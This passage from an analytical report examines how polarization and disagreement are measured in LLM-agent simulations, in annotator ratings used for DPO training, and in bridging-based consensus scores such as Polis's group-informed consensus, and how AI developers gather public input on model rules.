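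In a simulated network of 1,000 people in five communities, the coefficient started near 1/3, the value for a bell curve, and settled at 0.658. Across 100 Facebook college networks, it rose in all but five, and its median final value was 0.917. Musco and colleagues also calculated the share of a person's neighbors who are on the same side of the average opinion as that person. This share starts near one half when opinions are random, and its median final value in the college networks was 0.947.

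Musco and colleagues see this as an advantage because many people feel that society is becoming more polarized, and an index that always falls to zero can't reflect that. Their argument has some force if perceptions depend on which group someone belongs to and not on how far apart the groups are. But in the five-community network, the link probabilities imply that the gaps between communities shrink by about a third each round. After 20 rounds, they would be less than a thousandth of their original size, too small for any rating scale to detect.

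Convergence causes a different problem when agents answer on a scale of whole numbers. If 99 agents answer +2 and one answers +1, the variance is 0.01 and the uncorrected coefficient is 1. If the last agent also changes to +2, the variance is zero and the coefficient is undefined, because its formula divides by zero. TraitMix has such cases, and leaving them out of an average would remove the societies that agree most.

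In TraitMix, the coefficient rose by 0.121 in the high-Agreeableness societies and by 0.122 in the human-calibrated ones, although variance fell in both. One high-Agreeableness society ended with a 98 to 2 split on gun control. A lopsided distribution with a few dissenters raises the coefficient, as shown in the earlier comparison of rating distributions, so these increases probably reflect growing agreement.

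Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a similar case with newer models in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*. They placed five agents with fixed extreme views among 99 others in a simulated election. With GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, more than 77 percent of the agents ended near an end of the scale, and the bimodality coefficient was at least 0.650. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41.8 percent ended near an end, and the coefficient was 0.540, just below the usual threshold of 5/9 (about 0.556).

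Chen and colleagues describe the first three societies as polarized, but they also explain that most agents had moved toward the same end while a minority stayed nearer the center. This is a large majority with a tail rather than two opposing camps. The combined share of agents near either end can't show whether a society has split into opposing camps, because it would be 100 percent whether all the agents were at one end or divided between both. Reporting the share at each end separately would distinguish the two cases.

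### Separating variance from extremity

Some recent simulations measure disagreement and extremity separately. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) place opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 and report both variance, which they call polarization, and extremity, which they call extremization.

| Opinions | Variance | Extremization |
|---|---|---|
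| Everyone at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half at −0.2, half at 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three eighths each at −2/3 and 2/3, a quarter at 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| An even spread from −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

On this scale, variance can never exceed extremization. Variance is the average squared opinion minus the square of the mean, and the average squared opinion is at most the average absolute opinion because squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size. High variance therefore means that many opinions are far from neutral, but opinions can be extreme without any disagreement.

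Using both measures distinguishes the unanimous extreme society in the first row from one where everyone is neutral, which variance alone can't do. But the two measures don't show whether opinions form camps. The last two rows have the same scores, although one society has two camps with a smaller neutral group between them and the other has no camps. Researchers can usually publish the whole histogram, since a simulation records every agent's opinion.

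### What simulated agents can show about people

Simulations can show how an index can behave. If closure rises in a simulated society where ties have nothing to do with opinions, then high closure does not prove that there is an echo chamber, whether the members are people or AI agents. One clear counterexample is enough to establish this, however unrealistic the agents are.

Claims about how much human societies polarize need much more evidence than these simulations provide. In TraitMix, changing the model from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-14B raised the baseline variance from 1.26 to 1.86 and lowered closure from 0.36 to 0.05. The two sets of results can't both describe the same human population, and the simulation doesn't show which is closer. Yang's groups had only six to ten members, so they may not represent large networks.

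Realistic inputs don't solve this problem. In TraitMix, the human-calibrated societies were among the most insular, but their personality data came from volunteers who aren't a representative sample of any country. The agents also received those personalities as written descriptions. Bin Tareaf notes that a model can answer a personality questionnaire correctly by reading its own instructions, so a good score doesn't show that it will behave like a person with those traits over 30 rounds of discussion.

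Simulations are more useful for finding hypotheses to test on people. Bin Tareaf expected that societies with less polarization might make worse collective judgments, and had the agents estimate facts such as a country's forest area. Across the 258 runs on the main model, societies with more replies across the divide had more accurate average estimates (a correlation of 0.41). Part of this is arithmetic, because

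Squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Societies with more varied agents can therefore have better averages even if the agents learn nothing from the discussion. After Bin Tareaf controlled for this and for the variety of personalities, the correlation was 0.24. The corresponding correlations for variance, extremity and closure were no longer statistically significant.

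It is still unclear whether contact between opponents improves judgment. The agents barely changed their estimates during the discussion, and among runs with the same mix of personalities, the average correlation was only 0.11, which could be due to chance. Bin Tareaf proposes changing the feed while keeping the personalities fixed. If more contact then led to better estimates, researchers would have a specific prediction to test on people.

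## Training and aggregation experiments: what happens when disagreement is kept or removed

After measuring how divided annotators are, a developer still has to decide what to train on. There are five main ways to use the measurements, each with its own assumptions.

| Use | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Drop divided items | A high score mostly reflects noise or a badly written item |
| Give divided items less weight | The same, and scores are comparable between items |
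| Split the data by group | The division follows a characteristic that the developer has recorded |
| Send divided items to people for a decision | The most contested items get the highest scores |
| Train on the whole distribution of judgments | The annotators resemble the people the system will affect |

Dropping items is the riskiest use, because it can delete real conflicts. For example, dropping items with an nDFU above 0.2 removes every item on which a united minority of more than a sixth of the annotators opposes a united majority. Weighting has the same problem in a milder form, and it also penalizes items whose scores are high only because few people rated them. Sending items to people is less risky, since a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't delete anyone's judgment.

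*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows how a disagreement score could direct people to rules that may need rewriting. The researchers compared several models' responses to 300,000 scenarios and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of scores for the values each response favored. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial divergence among most of the models, and the researchers linked high disagreement to problems in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behavior. The standard deviation measures dispersion and can't detect whether the models split into camps, but that matters little if the purpose is to find unclear rules.

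### Five ways to handle the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these choices by training models. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with an average of 3.1 people rating each answer. All the prompts concerned gender. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

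The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. DPO shifts a model toward preferred answers and away from rejected ones without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1. The table shows what each method does to an answer that two people rate 1 (not toxic at all) and one person rates 5, along with the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

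| Method | What remains of ratings 1, 1 and 5 | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 1, 1 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a whole number | 2 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 1 or 5 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | Nothing | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a signal that majority voting suppresses.

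Averaging worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it erases disagreement. An average of 2 can come from ratings of 1, 1 and 4 or from three ratings of 2. Majority voting may therefore have done worse for a simpler reason, which is that three people using a five-point scale often produce no majority. The method picks a rating at random when all three differ, or when an answer has only two raters and they disagree. It performed about as well as using one person's rating, as one would expect if many of the votes were ties.

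The weak result for unanimous answers may also be due to the small dataset, since people's ratings differed on about 85 percent of answers and only about 260 were left to train on. The experiment did not include training on 260 randomly chosen answers, which would have shown how much the smaller dataset contributed to the weak result. The 85 percent figure also does not measure polarization, because it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreement just as it does ratings of 1 and 5.

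### Rating scales and training methods

Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. The reduction was 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the five-point scale achieved about 22 percent more than the binary one. The researchers created the shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, and for the binary version they discarded every "neutral" answer. The experiment therefore shows the effect of simplifying ratings after collecting them. People given only two options might have thought about the question differently.

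The paper reports p-values of about 0.014 for the five-point scale's advantage over each of the other two scales, but calls its advantage over the three-point scale marginal. That advantage is less than half as large as the other, so one of the p-values may be a misprint.

Another test compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training favors those that score above the average. Both methods used the combined ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This difference was larger than that between any two ways of handling disagreement, unless one of them kept only unanimous answers. Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding emotional awareness as a second goal weakened the effect on toxicity.

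### What the experiment shows about minorities

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. This figure is a difference in odds, not in ratings. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the odds would be 1 to 1 for women and 0.82 to 1 for men, so about 45 percent of men would agree. The reported 44 percent difference in emotional awareness between Black and White participants is also a difference in odds. If half of White participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, 59 percent of Black participants would agree.

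These differences also appeared in the trained models. Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gaps.

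GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs by its own standard of emotional awareness, and no participants rated them, so the scores don't show that White participants' feedback produces better models. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users and still get a lower score. Two experts checked 50 of the automated scores and agreed with them 85 percent of the time, but this doesn't show how each group would judge the outputs.

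The same gap affects the main result. A fall in average toxicity may benefit the people toxic language targets, but it doesn't show that training gave their judgments more influence. With about three raters per answer, the data can rarely show whether members of a minority agree with each other. Black participants made up 12.6 percent of the sample, so if the researchers assigned answers at random, only about 4 percent of answers with three raters would have had two or more Black raters.

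Keeping all the ratings also doesn't preserve the identity of those who disagree. Suppose 70 percent of the records for a pair prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B. If Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of A relative to that of B, the average DPO loss is

Loss = −0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ)

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.7, which gives Δ = 0.85. After a majority vote, all the records prefer A, and a larger Δ always lowers the loss. Keeping the minority's records therefore makes the model favor A less strongly. But the result is the same whether the 30 percent belong to one religious group or are a random mixture of people.

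To test fairness directly, researchers could ask members of each group to rate the outputs of models trained with each method. They could then report the lowest approval rate among the groups alongside average toxicity.

### Combining separate rewards for each group

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps the information that pooling loses, but someone still has to combine the rewards if everyone will use the same system. Suppose 90 percent of users belong to one group and 10 percent to another. Answer A has a reward of 2 for the larger group and −3 for the smaller, while answer B has a reward of 1 for both. Choosing the answer with the highest weighted average selects A, which averages 1.5 compared with 1 for B. Choosing the answer with the highest reward for its worse-off group selects B, because that reward is 1 for B and −3 for A.

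The second rule seems fairer to the minority, but ordinary preference data don't contain enough information to apply it. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so rewards of 7 for A and 11 for B would fit the smaller group's choices equally well. The lowest reward would then be 2 for A and 1 for B, and the second rule would favor A. The weighted average would still favor A, because the change raises both answers' averages by the same amount.

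Asking people whether each answer is acceptable avoids this problem, because an approval rate of zero means the same thing in every group. Several public consultation platforms collect these judgments.

### Group-informed consensus

On Polis, an online platform for public consultation, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups participants with similar votes and looks for statements that every group supports. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as

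Group-informed consensus = Π (A_g + 1) / (V_g + 2)

where A_g is the number of people in group g who agree with the statement, V_g is the number in that group who voted on it, and Π means multiplying the results for all groups. The added 1 and 2 set a group's estimated support to one half when nobody in it has voted.

Suppose everyone in two groups, one of 90 and one of 10, votes on two statements. All members of the larger group support the first statement, and none of the smaller group does. Seventy percent of each group supports the second.

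| Support | Majority vote | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 90 and 0 of 10 | 90% | 91/92 × 1/12 = 0.08 |
| 63 of 90 and 7 of 10 | 70% | 64/92 × 8/12 = 0.46 |

Majority voting ranks the first statement higher, but group-informed consensus ranks the second higher. The Computational Democracy Project designed the latter score to counter "tyranny of the majority", and even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members unite against it. This protection works only if the group has voted. If none of the ten had seen the first statement, its score would be 91/92 × 1/2 = 0.49, and it would rank above the second.

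Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. If the same 100 people formed five groups of 20 and 70 percent of each group supported a statement, its score would be 0.15 instead of 0.46. A fixed cutoff therefore means something different in each conversation.

### Bridging-based ranking

Group-informed consensus is one form of bridging-based ranking, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as selecting posts that diverse groups approve of. It is nearly the opposite of seeking the most divisive answer, although a statement everyone rejects is neither bridging nor divisive.

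A simpler version scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. In the example above, the first statement scores 0 and the second scores 0.70. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used this version with groups defined by age, gender, religion, race and political party. GPT-4 then turned the highest-scoring responses into draft policy clauses.

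Another method comes from Community Notes, the note-rating system on X. It estimates how much a statement's support depends on raters' viewpoints and how much support remains after accounting for those viewpoints. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, kept a statement if its lowest approval rate in any demographic group was high enough, or if the Community Notes method found broad support with little slant toward one side.

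Scoring statements by the product of the groups' approval rates can favor different statements than scoring them by the lowest rate. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 people in total support a statement. If support is 60 percent in both groups, the product is 0.36 and the minimum is 0.60. If 30 supporters come from each group, the product rises to 0.43 and the minimum falls to 0.43. With the number of supporters fixed, the product is highest when equal numbers come from each group, so each supporter in a small group counts for more.

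### The result depends on how the groups are found

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. In the earlier example, the software could have grouped the ten dissenters with 40 members of the majority and put the other 50 people in a second group. With the same votes, the statement that all ten oppose would then score 51/52 × 41/52 = 0.77. The statement with 70 percent support in each group would score only 0.48, so the scoring would no longer protect the minority.

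This is a practical concern because Polis's groups are not very stable. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyzed 119 Polis conversations with complete voting records. Polis updates its groups repeatedly during a conversation, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff grouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the number Polis reported in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Neither number is necessarily right, but the choice between them could change which statements look like common ground.

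The software considers only two to five groups, and it reported two in about three quarters of conversations. Like the programs that cut social networks in half, it looks for separate groups even if opinions form a smooth range, so a report of two groups is not evidence of polarization.

Blair and colleagues examined approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. In these votes, 47 percent of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but the Polis score ranked him 11th out of 12 candidates. It did so even though his supporters disagreed with one another about other candidates more than the supporters of its top-ranked candidate did.

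They propose using many divisions of the population instead of one. To score statement x, take another statement, y, and separate the people who approve of y from those who don't. Measure how well x does in both groups, repeat this for every other statement, and average the results. One version, called pairwise disagreement, uses

Score for one division = 4 × a₁ × a₂ × w × (1 − w)

where a₁ and a₂ are the approval rates of x in the two groups and w is the share of people in the first group. In one of their examples, two of six people approve of y. One of those two approves of x, as do three of the other four, so the score is 4 × 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.33. Averaged over all divisions, the score is high when a statement has many supporters who disagree with one another about other statements. A second version uses the lower of the two approval rates for each division.

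Both versions ranked Bayrou first and were more reliable than the Polis ranking when votes were missing. Blair and colleagues deleted votes from complete election data and compared each new ranking with the original one. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, the two new scores remained stable, but the Polis ranking became negatively correlated with the original when few votes were left. A typical public Polis dataset contains only about 15 percent of possible votes. However, the researchers grouped voters only once, while Polis carries its groups forward from one update to the next.

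The new scores still depend on which statements people submit. If people submitted ten near-identical statements about one issue, the division over that issue would count ten times, much as copies of an AI system can dominate a misalignment score.

### Do bridging scores favor bland statements?

Another objection to bridging is that a statement can win support from every side by committing to nothing. In Blair and colleagues' paper, for example, the statement with the highest pairwise-disagreement score in a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage began, "Something needs to be done to address income inequality", and called the policy a good but imperfect start. Seventy-two percent of voters approved of it. Under the version of the score that uses the lower approval rate, the top statement was instead that businesses should not pay less than a livable wage.

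Blair and colleagues suggest giving platitudes less weight, but only when using them to divide the population. This would make the divisions more meaningful while still letting platitudes get high scores.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness actually helps. They call a rule ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits in specific cases. If x̄ is the average judgment that a rule permits a case, from 0 to 1, the score for that case is

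Ambiguity = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The score is twice the fractionalization index for two categories, and the researchers average it over all cases. It reaches its maximum of 1 both when people divide into two firm camps and when everyone is unsure. This would be a flaw in a measure of polarization, but here either situation means the rule is unclear.

The researchers applied the score to four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They measured bridging as the lower of the two groups' approval rates. More ambiguous statements did not bridge significantly better in any conversation. In a separate British experiment, an AI system wrote statements for small groups who disagreed about political questions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken support without winning over opponents. As it rose, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or slightly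 agreed, while the share who disagreed changed little.

This is good evidence against the idea that vagueness generally creates agreement, but it doesn't fully resolve the objection. The ambiguity judgments came from language models simulating people. In the one comparison with real people, which covered 20 campus speech policies, simulated and human scores correlated at only 0.48. An average relationship across all statements is also weak evidence about the few that rank highest. Finally, a statement can be bland without being ambiguous. "AI systems should not help people commit murder" has a fairly clear meaning and would probably get support from every group, but it wouldn't settle any of the questions that divide them.

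Polis may also favor agreeable statements before it calculates any consensus score. Gelauff reconstructed the formula that usually decides which statements participants see. For otherwise equal statements with ten votes each, one with unanimous agreement gets 121 times the priority of one with unanimous disagreement. The formula also favors statements that separate the groups, which partly offsets this effect. A software error removed these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026, so researchers could compare conversations from that period with others to see how much the priorities matter.

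### Going beyond majority among people and AI systems

*Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, tests whether using the structure of a disagreement can improve a decision. In its study of people, language models used survey data to imitate different groups and predict how each would respond to a policy proposal. The system then searched for wording that would increase agreement and narrow the gaps between groups while keeping the proposal's intent.

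The chosen wording raised agreement among the simulated people. But the simulation didn't match real opinion well even before the rewriting, so the thesis treats the result as a way to screen proposals, not as a forecast. In a separate survey, 58.1 percent of real respondents agreed with a proposition from the project. Nobody asked a comparable group about the original wording at the same time, so the figure doesn't show whether rewriting helped.

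The thesis also studies how to combine several answers sampled from language models. Each group of answers keeps part of its support, depending on how uncertain the answers are, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Suppose 60 answers favor A and 40 favor B, and A's group passes some of its support to B's, which keeps all of its support. B wins if A keeps less than five sixths of its support, because A then has fewer than 50 of the 100 votes.

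In the first of two experiments, whether the method did better than majority voting depended on the model. In the second, it mostly matched majority voting on questions with one correct option. When a question could have several correct options, applying the method to each option separately improved accuracy by 1.9 to 6.3 F1 points. Uncertainty predicted correctness more consistently than similarity of reasoning did.

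The researchers could check whether overruling the majority helped because these questions have correct answers, but no such check exists when people disagree about values. Giving less weight to uncertain people might improve a factual estimate, but in a dispute about values it would give more influence to whoever is most certain.

### Public input at AI developers

Developers have also asked the public what rules AI systems should follow, instead of asking about individual answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project involving Anthropic, used Polis to gather principles from about 1,000 American adults and then trained a language model to follow them. The questions about how Polis finds groups apply here, because its output can determine which principles are used in training.

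Agreement on principles can still leave disagreement about answers. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73 percent of the time. A developer that measures only how divided people are over the principles may therefore miss disagreements that appear when a model applies them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. Overall agreement does not show whether the dissenters are concentrated in particular groups. If 90 percent of participants accept a rule, the other 10 percent could include nearly everyone of one religion or a tenth of every religion. Reporting the lowest approval rate among reasonably large groups would distinguish these cases.

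A follow-up by OpenAI describes a more informative format, in which participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Ratings further from zero meant they cared more. Like other ratings of preference strength, these can help distinguish conflict from indifference, which two-way votes can't do.

Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw them. Each of these criteria has only one rating, so no index can show whether it would unite or divide people. If the six listed criteria left out a minority's main concern, it could be among the ones participants wrote. Showing a selection of these to other participants, as Polis does with submitted statements, would let researchers measure support for them in each group.
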